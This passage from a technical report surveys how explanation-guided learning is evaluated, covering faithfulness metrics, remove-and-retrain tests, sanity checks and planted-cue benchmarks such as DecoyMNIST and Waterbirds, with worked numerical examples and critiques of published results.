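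Something close to Model B occurs in the *ERASER* results. In one dataset, the task is to decide whether a medical article reports that a treatment raised, lowered or did not change some outcome. The network that DeYoung and colleagues tested on it was poor (an F1 of 0.43), yet its sufficiency was −0.026 even when they picked the "important" words at random. A much better network (0.96 accuracy or F1), which judged whether one sentence follows from another, had a sufficiency of 0.389 with LIME, its best explainer. Judged by sufficiency alone, random words on the poor network would look better than LIME's words on the good one. Another reason not to compare the two scores is that the medical texts are about 4,800 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, while those in the other task are about 16.

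The medical network also shows that plausibility and faithfulness can differ widely. Its attention weights ranked the human-marked words highly, with an area under the precision-recall curve (a close relative of average precision) of 0.506, against 0.014 for random scores. But removing the words with the most attention left the network's confidence almost unchanged (comprehensiveness was −0.002). Measuring only agreement with annotators would have made these explanations look successful.

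An explainer usually gives every word a score, so the evaluator must decide how many words count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues describe taking as many top-ranked words as people marked on average in that dataset. For the results above, they instead averaged over several cut-offs, removing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|\mathcal{B}|}\big(p(x)-p(x\setminus r_k)\big)$$

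There are |𝓑| = 5 cut-offs, and *r*<sub>k</sub> contains the tokens up to cut-off *k*. The *k* = 0 term is presumably for the untouched text, where the difference is zero. If confidence falls by 0.02, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60 at the five cut-offs, the score is 1.32/6 = 0.22. This average is called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), and sufficiency has an analogous version. Averaging avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but it combines results for the few words a user would read with results for half of the document.

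### Deletion and insertion curves

For images, evaluators usually remove pixels step by step. In the deletion test that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko proposed in *RISE* (2018), the evaluator blanks out pixels from the most to the least important and plots the class probability against the share removed. A steep drop, and so a small area under the curve, indicates a faithful map. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and adds pixels in the same order, so a large area is better. With *T*<sub>s</sub> for the *s* highest-ranked pixels, the two areas are approximately

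$$\text{deletion}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}p(x\setminus T_s)\qquad\text{insertion}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}p(T_s)$$

*S* is normally the number of pixels in the image, but *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that some studies stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of them. Scores with different stopping points aren't comparable.

Averaged over the same steps, the text measures comprehensiveness and sufficiency equal *p*(*x*) minus the deletion area and *p*(*x*) minus the insertion area, respectively. The two measures in each pair therefore rank explainers the same way for one model on one image, but they can disagree when comparing two models. Suppose one network starts at a confidence of 0.90, another starts at 0.40, and both fall to zero in a straight line as pixels are removed. Their deletion areas are 0.45 and 0.20, and lower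 is better, so the less confident network scores better. Their comprehensiveness scores are also 0.45 and 0.20, but higher is better on that measure, so the more confident network scores better.

This problem can affect evaluations of EGL because they compare a model trained with the explanation loss to one trained without it. If the extra loss makes a network less confident, deletion can improve while comprehensiveness gets worse, even if the explanations are as faithful as before. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) uses toy models to illustrate that the lowest and highest scores any explanation could reach depend on the model's inner workings. It proposes rescaling each score between those limits so that scores can be compared between models. This takes much more computation, because finding the limits requires searching over orders in which to remove the features.

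According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharper heat maps score better on deletion, while more spread-out maps score better on insertion because they bring in useful secondary information early. An EGL loss that concentrates the map on a small object could therefore improve the deletion score and worsen the insertion score.

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, use a cheaper kind of normalisation. They measure how much confidence the model gains from seeing the text instead of a blank input, *D* = *p*(*x*) − *p*(0), and express both measures relative to that gain. With negative differences set to zero, their formulas simplify to

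$$\text{NormComp}=\frac{p(x)-p(x\setminus r)}{D}\qquad\text{NormSuff}=1-\frac{p(x)-p(r)}{D}$$

Higher is now better for both scores. If Model A gives the positive class a probability of 0.20 on a blank input, *D* is 0.70, normalised comprehensiveness is 0.60/0.70 = 0.86 and normalised sufficiency is 1 − 0.05/0.70 = 0.93. Model B gives 0.55 on a blank input, the same as on the full input, so *D* is zero and neither score is defined. This is appropriate for a model whose output doesn't depend on its input, but scores can also be erratic on texts where *D* is close to zero.

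Normalisation didn't make the scores comparable across datasets. Chrysostomou and Aletras trained BERT, a language model, to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative, then tested it on other reviews without retraining. Normalised comprehensiveness often rose on the unfamiliar text, although they had expected explanations to become less faithful. With DeepLift, an explainer that compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, it rose from 0.16 on Yelp to 0.21 on film-review sentences and 0.23 on full film reviews. Scores for randomly chosen words also rose, from 0.12 to 0.17 and 0.19, so DeepLift's lead over random was 0.04 on all three datasets. The whole increase came from the model losing confidence more easily, whichever words were removed.

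They recommend trusting an explainer on shifted data only if it beats random scores, and treating a larger margin as a sign of greater faithfulness. The same comparison is useful in EGL, where the model changes instead of the data. Each model needs its own random baseline, because a single baseline from the original model would hide this kind of shift.

### Consistency across similar inputs

A further group of tests checks whether similar inputs get similar explanations. In their survey of EGL, Gao and colleagues describe a measure called Data Consistency:

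$$\text{Data Consistency}=\big|\,g(f,\langle X_i,Y_i\rangle)-g(f,\langle X_i\setminus M,Y_i\rangle)\,\big|$$

As before, *g* is the explainer and *f* the model, and *M* is now a random mask that hides *K* input features. The formula is a distance between explanations, so lower is better. The survey states that higher is better, which contradicts its assumption that very similar inputs should have similar explanations. If a three-word text has scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the masked version has 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the distance is 0.2. If the masked scores are instead 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the explanation is less consistent and the distance is 1.0. A higher value is better only if the evaluator reverses the sign or uses a measure of similarity. Another method in the survey measures similarity by finding each text's nearest neighbours in meaning and wording and computing the IoU of their explanations.

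Even with the direction corrected, consistency is weak evidence of faithfulness. An explainer that always highlights the centre of the image is perfectly consistent, but its explanations contain no information about the model. A faithful explanation should also change when the mask hides a feature that the model depends on. The measure uses absolute instead of squared differences partly to reduce the penalty in such cases. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) handles this sensibly by scoring stability and faithfulness separately and requiring a good explanation to have both, along with plausibility.

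Another reason for caution in EGL is that some methods already train the model to give consistent explanations when parts of the input are missing. For these methods, a good consistency score may show only that the training loss went down.

### When confidence falls because the input is strange

The main objection to all of these removal tests is that the altered inputs are unlike anything in the training data. When a grey patch replaces a dog's head in a photograph, a network's confidence may fall because it was not trained on images with such patches, rather than because the head is missing. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) notes that evaluators typically delete words or replace features with a fixed value, and argues for altered inputs that resemble the training data.

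Masking can also add evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may mistake an oval region pasted onto a plain canvas for a balloon. For insertion, they start from a blurred image to avoid sharp edges. For deletion, they use a constant grey instead, because a good classifier can use the surroundings to fill in the detail lost when a small region is blurred. These choices are reasonable, but they mean the score depends on how pixels are removed as well as on the explanation.

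The objection affects some tests more than others. *Making Sense of Dependence* favors deletion over insertion because deletion starts with the original image and alters it gradually, whereas insertion starts with a blank one. This advantage is greatest in the first few steps, since a complete deletion curve also ends at a blank image. Similarly, a review missing a tenth of its words is still readable, but a review cut down to a tenth of its words, as sufficiency tests often require, may not be.

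Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how much the scores depend on a model's response to strange inputs. They built a wrapper around an existing classifier and explainer that detects whether a text is complete, contains only its highlighted words, or is missing them. The wrapper sends complete texts to the original classifier. It sets the confidence in the associated class to 1 for highlighted words alone and to 0 for texts without them. Explanations and predictions for ordinary texts stay essentially the same.

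On film reviews, comprehensiveness with attention rose from 0.18 to 0.89, while the classifier's F1 stayed at 92.4. Even for randomly highlighted words, comprehensiveness rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above the 0.38 that LIME, the best real explainer, scored without the wrapper. Sufficiency barely changed for the real explainers because the classifier was already about 86% confident when it saw only the highlighted words. Comprehensiveness could rise much more because the classifier was still 78% confident when those words were removed.

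This wrapper shows that a model can gain 0.7 points of comprehensiveness through its behaviour on texts that no user would submit. No honest researcher would release it, and its success doesn't show that published scores are wrong.

### Retraining on the altered data

One response is to train the model without the removed features before testing it. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this method as ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The evaluator ranks the features of every image, removes the highest-ranked share from both the training and test data, trains a new network on what is left and measures its accuracy. Because results vary between training runs, the study repeated training five times for each explainer and each share removed. If accuracy drops, the removed features carried information that the rest could not replace. On artificial data,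 accuracy after retraining held steady until 75% of the features had been removed and removal reached the informative ones.

If accuracy doesn't drop, the result is harder to interpret, because the removed features may have been irrelevant or the remaining ones may contain the same information. When several features are completely redundant, accuracy might not fall until all of them are removed. In the original experiments with real images, many popular explainers did no better than random rankings.

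Hsia and colleagues object that the retrained network is not the one whose explanations are being tested. This is a serious problem for EGL, which tries to change which part of the data a model uses, because ordinary retraining measures what the data contain. Suppose the corrected leaf classifier from the start of this report relies on the leaf, and its heat map faithfully highlights the leaf. ROAR would remove the leaf from every image and train a new network, which could then use the agar. The new network's accuracy would probably stay high, so the faithful heat map would fail the test.

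*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) traces ROAR's poor results to a similar gap. ROAR relies on the assumption that removing the top-ranked features leaves almost no information about the label. But an explanation covers only what the model learned to use, and the model may not have learned everything useful in the data. The new network can use whatever the old one missed.

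Cai and colleagues also identify a problem that arises even when the model uses a feature and the explainer reports it correctly. Many explainers give negative scores to features that count against the predicted class, and ROAR removes the highest-scoring features first, so strongly negative features remain. Suppose pointed ears appear in 80 pictures of foxes and 20 of dogs, and get positive scores in the fox pictures and negative ones in the dog pictures. ROAR therefore removes the ears from the foxes but leaves them on the dogs. This raises the chance that a picture with pointed ears shows a dog from 20% to 100%, so the new network can use the ears to recognise dogs more easily. The paper proves this effect in general for a feature shared by two classes.

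Parts of the correct object can get negative scores too, because most classifiers pass their class scores through a softmax, which turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. If "dog" and "fox" start with equal class scores, and a feature raises the dog score by 0.5 and the fox score by 1.5, the probability of "dog" falls from 0.50 to 0.27, even though the feature was evidence for a dog. Negative scores on parts of the dog therefore don't indicate a bad explanation.

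As a remedy, Cai and colleagues reverse the test with KEAR ("keep and retrain"). The evaluator keeps the highest-ranked features, removes the rest and retrains, so higher accuracy is better. They compared KEAR with ROAR on three small image datasets, removing 90% of the features. The explainers were plain gradients, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a straight line from a blank baseline to the image. Under ROAR, all three explainers did worse than random, and their order changed between datasets, with integrated gradients first on one and last on another. Under KEAR, integrated gradients came first on all three datasets.

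Retraining also takes a lot of computing time, so a version called KAFT-C fine-tunes only the network's final classification layer on the altered images. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training epochs, it ran about 100 times faster than KEAR. It is also the most promising retraining test for EGL because it freezes the hidden layers that the explanation loss shaped, though a new final layer could still use features that the old one ignored.

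The evidence for these tests is partly circular, however. Cai and colleagues expected integrated gradients to score best on theoretical grounds, and they treat the fact that it did as support for their tests. But when it scored about as badly as random rankings on ImageNet for a Transformer called SwinT, they blamed the explainer, plausibly. For the function (*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>)², integrated gradients from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives both inputs a score of zero because they cancel out along the whole path, although changing either one alone would change the output. Adding noise to the path raised the scores again on SwinT, which fits this account. Still, the tests need some independent check, because results that agree with theory are counted as support for them, while results that disagree are blamed on the explainer.

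Keeping only the selected features creates another problem, because the choice of features can reveal the label. Hsia and colleagues discuss an explainer that selects a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. A second model trained on the selected features can classify perfectly, even though the punctuation explains nothing. They showed that two such ways of encoding the label get optimal scores from EVAL-X, an evaluator model trained on randomly masked inputs to catch this problem. KEAR would presumably have the same weakness if an explainer kept the top-left corner for dogs and the bottom-right for cats.

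The texture of a heat map can also confound ROAR scores. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that the scores depend partly on the structure of the data, regardless of how good the model or explainer is. It recommends reporting each map's total variation (how much the scores of neighbouring pixels differ), because total variation contributes to this bias. EGL often makes maps smoother or more compact, so a change in ROAR score after training may reflect the new texture.

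### Randomising the model's weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tests explanations by changing the model rather than the inputs. The evaluator replaces the trained weights with random ones (all at once, cumulatively from layer to layer, or in one layer at a time) and compares the explanations before and after. For a linear model *f*(*x*) = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>, the gradient is (*w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub>), so new weights must produce a new explanation. If an explainer produces nearly the same map for a random network, its maps provide little information about what the trained network learned.

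This check can rule out a bad explainer, but passing it shows only that the explanation depends on the weights in some way. The result also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with tasks in which each image contains several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and only one determines the label. The maps highlighted the object that mattered and looked clearly different from those of a random network. Plain backpropagation and guided backpropagation (a variant that blocks negative signals) both passed the modified test, so it gave no reason to prefer either explainer.

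In an EGL study, the check is most useful before training, when researchers choose the guided explainer. If that explainer barely responds to the model's weights, a loss based on it is unlikely to change the model's behaviour as intended. Researchers should repeat the check on the trained model, because the explanation loss may have changed how well the explainer works on that model.

### Models trained on masked inputs

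EGL makes the masked-input problem worse because some methods use masked inputs during training. Saliency-guided training, for example, masks low-scoring features and penalises the model if its prediction changes. The ordinary model in the comparison has had no such training, so any test that masks the input favours the EGL model on sufficiency and insertion, even if its explanations are no more faithful.

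A random baseline for each model can expose this. Suppose that a study finds the following sufficiency scores, where lower is better:

| | Model's own explanation | Random highlighting | Lead over random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| EGL with masked inputs | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The improvement from 0.30 to 0.05 is large, but random highlighting improved by the same amount. The simplest interpretation is that missing words affect the EGL model less. Comprehensiveness could then get worse, because the model may stay confident even after its most important words are removed.

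Some methods train on the same metrics used to evaluate them. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* adds differentiable versions of the insertion and deletion scores to the training loss, so those scores should improve. The improvement may come from more faithful explanations, or the model may have learned to be confident when given only the highlighted pixels and unconfident when those pixels are grey. This second behaviour would be a learned version of the wrapper that Hsia and colleagues built by hand. Their experiment shows that such behaviour is enough to inflate the scores, but it doesn't show how often ordinary EGL training produces it.

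The fairest control is to train the ordinary model on masked inputs too. The 2021 paper on the out-of-distribution problem proposes adding randomly masked copies of the training examples, so that the model has already seen masked inputs before it is tested on them. In an EGL study, both models would need the same amount of masking and the same fill colour or replacement token, with random masks for the control and explanation-based masks for the EGL model. If the EGL model still has a larger lead over its own random baseline than the control does, familiarity with masking is a much less likely explanation. Testing with a fill that neither model saw in training, such as blur instead of grey, would also help detect a model that has learned to react to the fill itself.

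## Testing what the model relies on

An evaluator can test whether EGL changed what the model relies on by altering part of the input and recording what happens to the output. This test needs no explainer, so a misleading heat map can't affect the result. The evaluator can use a human mask to choose which part to alter, or plant a cue that is certain to be irrelevant.

### Tests built on human masks

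*VISFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) proposes three such tests for visual question answering, in which a model receives an image and a question and picks an answer from a fixed list. A separate network detects objects in the image, and the model receives a vector of numbers for each object's bounding box rather than pixels. Human marks determine which boxes are important for the question. To hide a box, the evaluator replaces every number in its vector with −1.

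Let *e* be the important boxes and *u* the unimportant ones, and let *x*<sub>e</sub> be the input with only the boxes in *e* visible. The model gives answer *k* the probability *f*<sub>k</sub>, *ŷ* is its most probable answer and *y* is the correct one. The three "right for the right reason" (RRR) metrics are averages over the test images of

$$\text{RRR-Sufficiency:}\quad \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}(x_e)=y\big]$$

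$$\text{RRR-Uncertainty:}\quad \max_k f_k(x_u)$$

$$\text{RRR-Invariance:}\quad \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}(x_e)=\hat{y}(x_{e\cup u_j})\big]$$

The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and each *u*<sub>j</sub> is a random selection of unimportant boxes. RRR-Sufficiency is accuracy with only the important boxes. RRR-Uncertainty is confidence with only the unimportant boxes, so lower is better. RRR-Invariance is how often the answer stays the same when some unimportant boxes are added back.

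Suppose the question is "What colour is the bus?" and the correct answer is red. The detector found a bus, a tree, a shop and a pedestrian, and a person marked only the bus as important.

| Visible boxes | Most probable answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | Red | 0.80 |
| Tree, shop, pedestrian | Green | 0.35 |
| Bus, tree | Red | 0.75 |
| Bus, shop | Red | 0.60 |
| Bus, tree, shop, pedestrian | Green | 0.50 |

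The model answers correctly from the bus alone, so RRR-Sufficiency is 1 for this image. RRR-Uncertainty is 0.35. The answer is the same as for the bus alone in two of the last three rows, so RRR-Invariance is 2/3. Adding just the tree or just the shop doesn't change the answer, but adding the full set of distractions does.

No single metric is enough. A model that answers "red" to every question scores perfectly on invariance, and a model that is unsure about everything scores very well on uncertainty. When Ying and colleagues added only a loss that trains the model to be unsure without the important boxes, RRR-Uncertainty improved from 55% to 4% (lower is better), but RRR-Sufficiency worsened from 49% to 11%.

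RRR-Sufficiency is easy to confuse with the sufficiency score used to test faithfulness. That score keeps the features the model's explanation highlights, whereas RRR-Sufficiency keeps the features a person marked and checks the answer against the correct label. Suppose the heat map of the misled leaf classifier highlights the agar, and the classifier is 97% confident on the full image and 95% confident on the agar alone. Sufficiency is the difference, 0.02, which is nearly perfect. If the classifier gives the wrong answer when given only the leaf, RRR-Sufficiency for that image is 0.

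The RRR metrics share the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Ying and colleagues trained one model on random subsets of boxes, without human marks, and its RRR-Sufficiency rose from 48.8% to 73.6%. Training on subsets chosen from human marks raised the score only a little further, to 76.9%, so most of the improvement came from training with missing boxes.

Errors in the human marks also affect the results. The marks in this study were graded importance scores, and the researchers had to set a threshold by hand for each of their three datasets (0.85, 0.55 and 0.3). If a relevant box falls below the threshold, a model that uses it will lose points on RRR-Invariance.

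### Planting a cue and breaking it

When experimenters plant a cue in the data, nobody has to judge whether it is relevant. A model that relies on the cue makes more mistakes once the experimenters remove the cue's correlation with the label.

DecoyMNIST, the set of digits with grey squares that Ross and colleagues made, is now a standard benchmark. Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2025), in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, give the shade as 255 − 25*k* for digit *k*, so a 0 comes with a white square and a 9 with a very dark one. On the test images, a network that used only the square would be right about 10% of the time, while one that used only the digit would score as well as on ordinary MNIST.

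In skin-lesion images, the cue arose by accident. The ISIC archive pools images from many independent medical groups. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) traces its coloured patches to a study of moles in children, in which researchers placed large, bright patches next to healthy moles. A patch is therefore a strong sign that the lesion is benign, although it has nothing to do with the skin. To break this link, the 2025 paper cuts out patches and blends them onto images of melanoma, while *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) covers patches with clean skin from another region. Either edit gives two versions of the same lesion image, with and without a patch, so a change in the output can only come from the patch or from traces of the editing.

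Waterbirds is a dataset of birds cut out of one photo collection and pasted onto landscapes from another. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes four groups in the dataset, with each kind of bird shown on land and on water. In the usual version, about 95% of the training birds have the matching background. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) also uses a 100% version, in which the training data contain no landbirds on water or waterbirds on land. A network trained on that version cannot learn from the labels alone that the background is irrelevant.

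### Worst-group accuracy

If most test images still follow the training pattern, average accuracy hides the mistakes that a cue causes. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) therefore reports average accuracy next to worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any of the predefined groups:

$$\text{WGA}=\min_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}_i=y_i\big]$$

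where *n*<sub>g</sub> is the number of test images in group *g*. Here is an invented example with 1,000 test images:

| Group | Images | Correct before EGL | Correct after EGL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 700 | 679 (97%) | 651 (93%) |
| Landbird on water | 50 | 35 (70%) | 43 (86%) |
| Waterbird on land | 50 | 20 (40%) | 40 (80%) |
| Waterbird on water | 200 | 190 (95%) | 180 (90%) |
| All | 1,000 | 924 (92.4%) | 914 (91.4%) |

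Average accuracy fell by one point, but worst-group accuracy rose from 40% to 80%. The table also shows the accuracy gap between backgrounds, which is a more direct estimate of how much the model relies on them. Accuracy on waterbirds was 55 points higher on water than on land before EGL, and 10 points higher afterwards.

Worst-group accuracy is often noisy because the worst group tends to be small. With 50 images and an accuracy of 40%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. Worst-group accuracy is also less informative when the groups are the classes, as in some studies of DecoyMNIST. Each group then mixes images where the cue helps with images where it misleads, and the lowest score may just be that of the hardest class.

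### Six methods on three datasets

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compares six methods of explanatory interactive learning, a form of EGL in which a user sees a prediction with its explanation and can correct both. The main experiments needed no user because every training image came with a mask.

Four of the methods penalise the importance assigned to the region of the cue. Ross and colleagues' loss uses input gradients, and Schramowski and colleagues' version uses Grad-CAM. RBR uses influence functions, which require second derivatives. CDEP uses contextual decomposition, which separates a region's contribution to the output from that of the rest of the image, layer by layer. HINT instead rewards Grad-CAM scores on the relevant object. CE (for "counterexamples") adds copies of the training images in which the pixels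 of the cue are random, and has no explanation loss.

Besides accuracy, Friedrich and colleagues report a wrong-reason measure (WR), the share of the cue that the heat map highlights:

$$\text{WR}=\frac{\sum_i b_\alpha(s_i)\,M_i}{\sum_i M_i}$$

*M*<sub>i</sub> is 1 for pixels of the cue and 0 elsewhere. Negative pixel scores are set to zero, and the scores are then rescaled to between 0 and 1. The function *b*<sub>α</sub> turns the rescaled score *s*<sub>i</sub> of pixel *i* into 1 if it exceeds the threshold α and 0 otherwise. The suggested threshold is the mean score over all test heat maps. If the cue is a grey square of 16 pixels and 4 of them score above the threshold, WR is 0.25. WR is the heat map's recall with the cue as the mask, so lower is better.

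The datasets were DecoyMNIST, a version with the same squares on small clothing images (DecoyFMNIST), and the 2019 ISIC skin lesion dataset. The table gives test accuracy and WR under Grad-CAM in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Method | DecoyMNIST accuracy | DecoyMNIST WR | DecoyFMNIST accuracy | DecoyFMNIST WR | ISIC accuracy | ISIC WR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No EGL | 78.9 | 38.7 | 58.3 | 34.8 | 88.4 | 35.2 |
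| Input-gradient penalty | 98.8 | 13.3 | 89.4 | 24.2 | 88.1 | 27.4 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4 | 1.5 | 78.6 | 4.6 | 88.4 | 0.9 |
| RBR | 99.1 | 15.2 | 87.6 | 16.0 | 80.3 | 28.5 |
| CDEP | 97.1 | 27.8 | 76.7 | 39.1 | 87.9 | 5.4 |
| HINT | 96.6 | 46.8 | 58.2 | 27.8 | 87.7 | 22.0 |
| CE | 98.9 | 14.7 | 87.7 | 24.4 | 87.5 | 36.6 |

Without any squares, ordinary training reached 98.8% accuracy on the digits and 89.1% on the clothing. The input-gradient penalty recovered all of the lost accuracy on both, and every method recovered most of it on the digits.

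Accuracy and WR conflict most clearly for HINT. On the digits, HINT raised accuracy by almost 18 points, but WR also rose, even with Grad-CAM, the explainer that HINT guides. On the clothing, WR fell but accuracy didn't improve. Judging by WR alone, one would conclude that HINT failed on the digits and worked on the clothing. Accuracy is the better guide here because squares with random shades should mislead any network that still relies on them, whatever its heat map highlights. CDEP also raised accuracy on the clothing by 18 points while WR rose. Friedrich and colleagues state that WR fell for all methods on all datasets, but it rose in 5 of 54 comparisons across the three explainers they used.

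Measured WR also depends on the explainer. After training with the input-gradient penalty, WR on the digits was 0% with input gradients, 13% with Grad-CAM and 32% with LIME. The 0% is expected because the loss penalised exactly those gradients. Accuracy had returned to the level of the clean dataset, so the 32% probably comes more from LIME's blocky maps than from any remaining use of the square.

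On skin lesions, no method improved accuracy, while the Grad-CAM penalty reduced WR from 35.2% to 0.9%. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the training can improve explanations even where it doesn't improve accuracy. A simpler explanation for the flat accuracy is that they removed all images with patches from the test set, which takes the cue away without making it misleading. A network that predicts "benign" whenever there is a patch, and otherwise examines the lesion, makes no patch-related mistakes on such a test. WR is defined only for images with a patch, because its denominator is the area of the cue, so the two scores describe different images and don't really conflict. The Grad-CAM penalty also reduced WR when measured with both non-guided explainers (from 33% to 12% with input gradients and from 64% to 35% with LIME), which is moderate evidence that the network relied less on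 the patches. Accuracy on malignant lesions with patches would have been a much better test.

Friedrich and colleagues also tested whether the content of the masks mattered by moving them to a small rectangle at the top or bottom edge of the image, where there was neither a digit nor a square. With these masks, CDEP gained 17.8 points on DecoyMNIST, compared with 18.2 with the correct ones, so its success there is no evidence that it learned from the masks. The input-gradient penalty gained 3.3 points, compared with 19.9 with the correct masks. RBR lost 22.1 points, which they attribute to a collapse in training. Masks covering only half of the correct region mostly worked about as well as complete ones, except with CE. Strangely, HINT gained 21 points on the clothing images with half-masks and nothing with complete ones, so its failure in the main comparison may be due more to tuning than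 to rewarding the right region.

### Newer results

Since 2025, several studies have replaced human masks with masks from models trained on images and text. Koebler and colleagues divide a classifier's heat map into regions and have GPT-4o judge, from a short description of each class, which regions are irrelevant. They then fine-tune the classifier with the loss of Ross and colleagues. One of their datasets tests whether the classifier can recognise arthritis in knee X-rays. A letter marking the left or right knee appears on 50% of the healthy training images but only 2.5% of the arthritic ones, while in the test set the letters are equally common in both classes. Fine-tuning raised worst-group accuracy by 16 points without lowering overall accuracy. It also significantly improved performance on skin lesions, this time with a test set that included malignant lesions with patches.

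When the smaller GPT-4o-mini judged the X-ray regions, only 42% of its verdicts were correct, yet worst-group accuracy still rose by 9 points. A minority of good masks may be enough, or some of the gain may come from penalising gradients anywhere in the image. Training with random masks would distinguish these two explanations.

Yang (2026), in *Vision-Language Guided Evidence Alignment for Robust Classification*, trains a network so that its class activation maps, which are close relatives of Grad-CAM, match regions that an image-and-text model finds for a prompt such as "bird". Yang compares this method with AFR, which uses no explanations and retrains only the final layer, giving more weight to examples that the network predicts poorly. Worst-group accuracy on the two versions of Waterbirds was:

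| Training | 95% matching backgrounds | 100% matching backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.2 | 40.3 |
| AFR | 90.4 | 38.4 |
| Yang's method | 87.1 | 84.8 |

AFR was slightly better when the training data included some birds on the wrong background. When there were none, AFR had no informative examples to give more weight to and did no better than ordinary training. In that case, the masks supplied information missing from the labels, which is probably the strongest case for EGL in this literature.

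However, Yang tuned every method on a validation set with equal numbers of each bird on both backgrounds, so the tuning used the groups missing from training. On DecoyMNIST, Yang reused the settings from Waterbirds and still raised accuracy from 45.9% to 96.6%, which suggests that the method doesn't depend entirely on tuning against the cue in question. That gain is hard to compare with other work because ordinary training scored 55% on this benchmark for Ross and colleagues and 79% for Friedrich and colleagues. Methods with nearly the same final accuracy can therefore appear to gain anywhere from 20 to 50 points.

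The most varied test so far, by Dembinsky and colleagues, is less encouraging. They planted three kinds of cue in pictures of clothing: a coloured patch in the corner, a type of background, and a colour cast over the whole image. The cue matched the clothing class in 50%, 80% or 95% of training images. Losses that constrain the explanation raised average accuracy on test images with random cues by at most 1.6 points. Training on extra images that showed only the clothing raised it by up to 4.8 points. These figures are probably optimistic, because the main results use the penalty weight that gave each method its highest accuracy on those same test images. Gains were clearest when the cue matched the class in 95% of training images, and there was no noteworthy gain on images without a planted cue.

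They also measured reliance directly, by subtracting accuracy on images with only the cue from accuracy on images with only the clothing:

$$\Phi=A_{\text{foreground only}}-A_{\text{cue only}}$$

If a network scores 40% on the clothing alone and 90% on the cue alone, Φ is −50 points. If EGL changes these scores to 60% and 30%, Φ rises to +30, which reflects a real shift towards the clothing. But if they change to 25% and 20%, Φ rises to +5 even though the network has become worse at recognising clothing. Dembinsky and colleagues saw something like this with a loss that discourages confident predictions when the clothing is missing. The loss sometimes lowered accuracy on the cue, but often lowered accuracy on the clothing as well. Researchers therefore need to report both accuracies along with Φ.

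Training on clothing-only images improved Φ most reliably. Some of that improvement probably comes from familiarity, since the extra training images and the clothing-only test images share a plain background in the dataset's average colour. Accuracy also improved on the random-cue test images, which don't share this advantage, so a real change in what the model relies on is more likely.

### What success on a planted cue says about other cues

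Planted-cue benchmarks are easier than most real problems because the cue is known, simple, and separable from the object.

Making a cue mask, measuring worst-group accuracy, and building a validation set that breaks the link between the cue and the label all require knowing what the cue is. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of how models learn misleading cues, observes that people must be aware of such a cue before they can correct it. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey on language models, calls the assumption of known cues idealised, since in many tasks the cues are unknown or several are present at once.

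The skin-lesion images show how this can go wrong. *ICON decomposition* (2026) works with seven kinds of natural artefact that researchers have annotated in the ISIC images, including rulers and sticking plasters. Friedrich and colleagues penalised only the coloured patches, and the Grad-CAM map of the corrected network then highlighted the dark corners found in some of the images, a cue they hadn't known about. One heat map doesn't prove that the network relied on the corners, but such a failure is plausible because penalising one cue doesn't discourage the use of another. Worst-group accuracy with groups based on patches would not reveal reliance on the corners. Friedrich and colleagues warn that a model that avoids the known wrong reason isn't necessarily using the right one.

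Masks of the relevant object are a partial solution, because they allow the loss to penalise everything else without anyone having to list the cues. In Koebler and colleagues' skin-lesion experiment, GPT-4o marked regions outside the lesion as irrelevant even when they contained no patch. The researchers argue that this also removes cues such as slight shadows and reflections, which would be an advantage over masks of a single cue. However, their test groups were based only on the patches, so the experiment supports the claim about patches but does not test the one about shadows and reflections.

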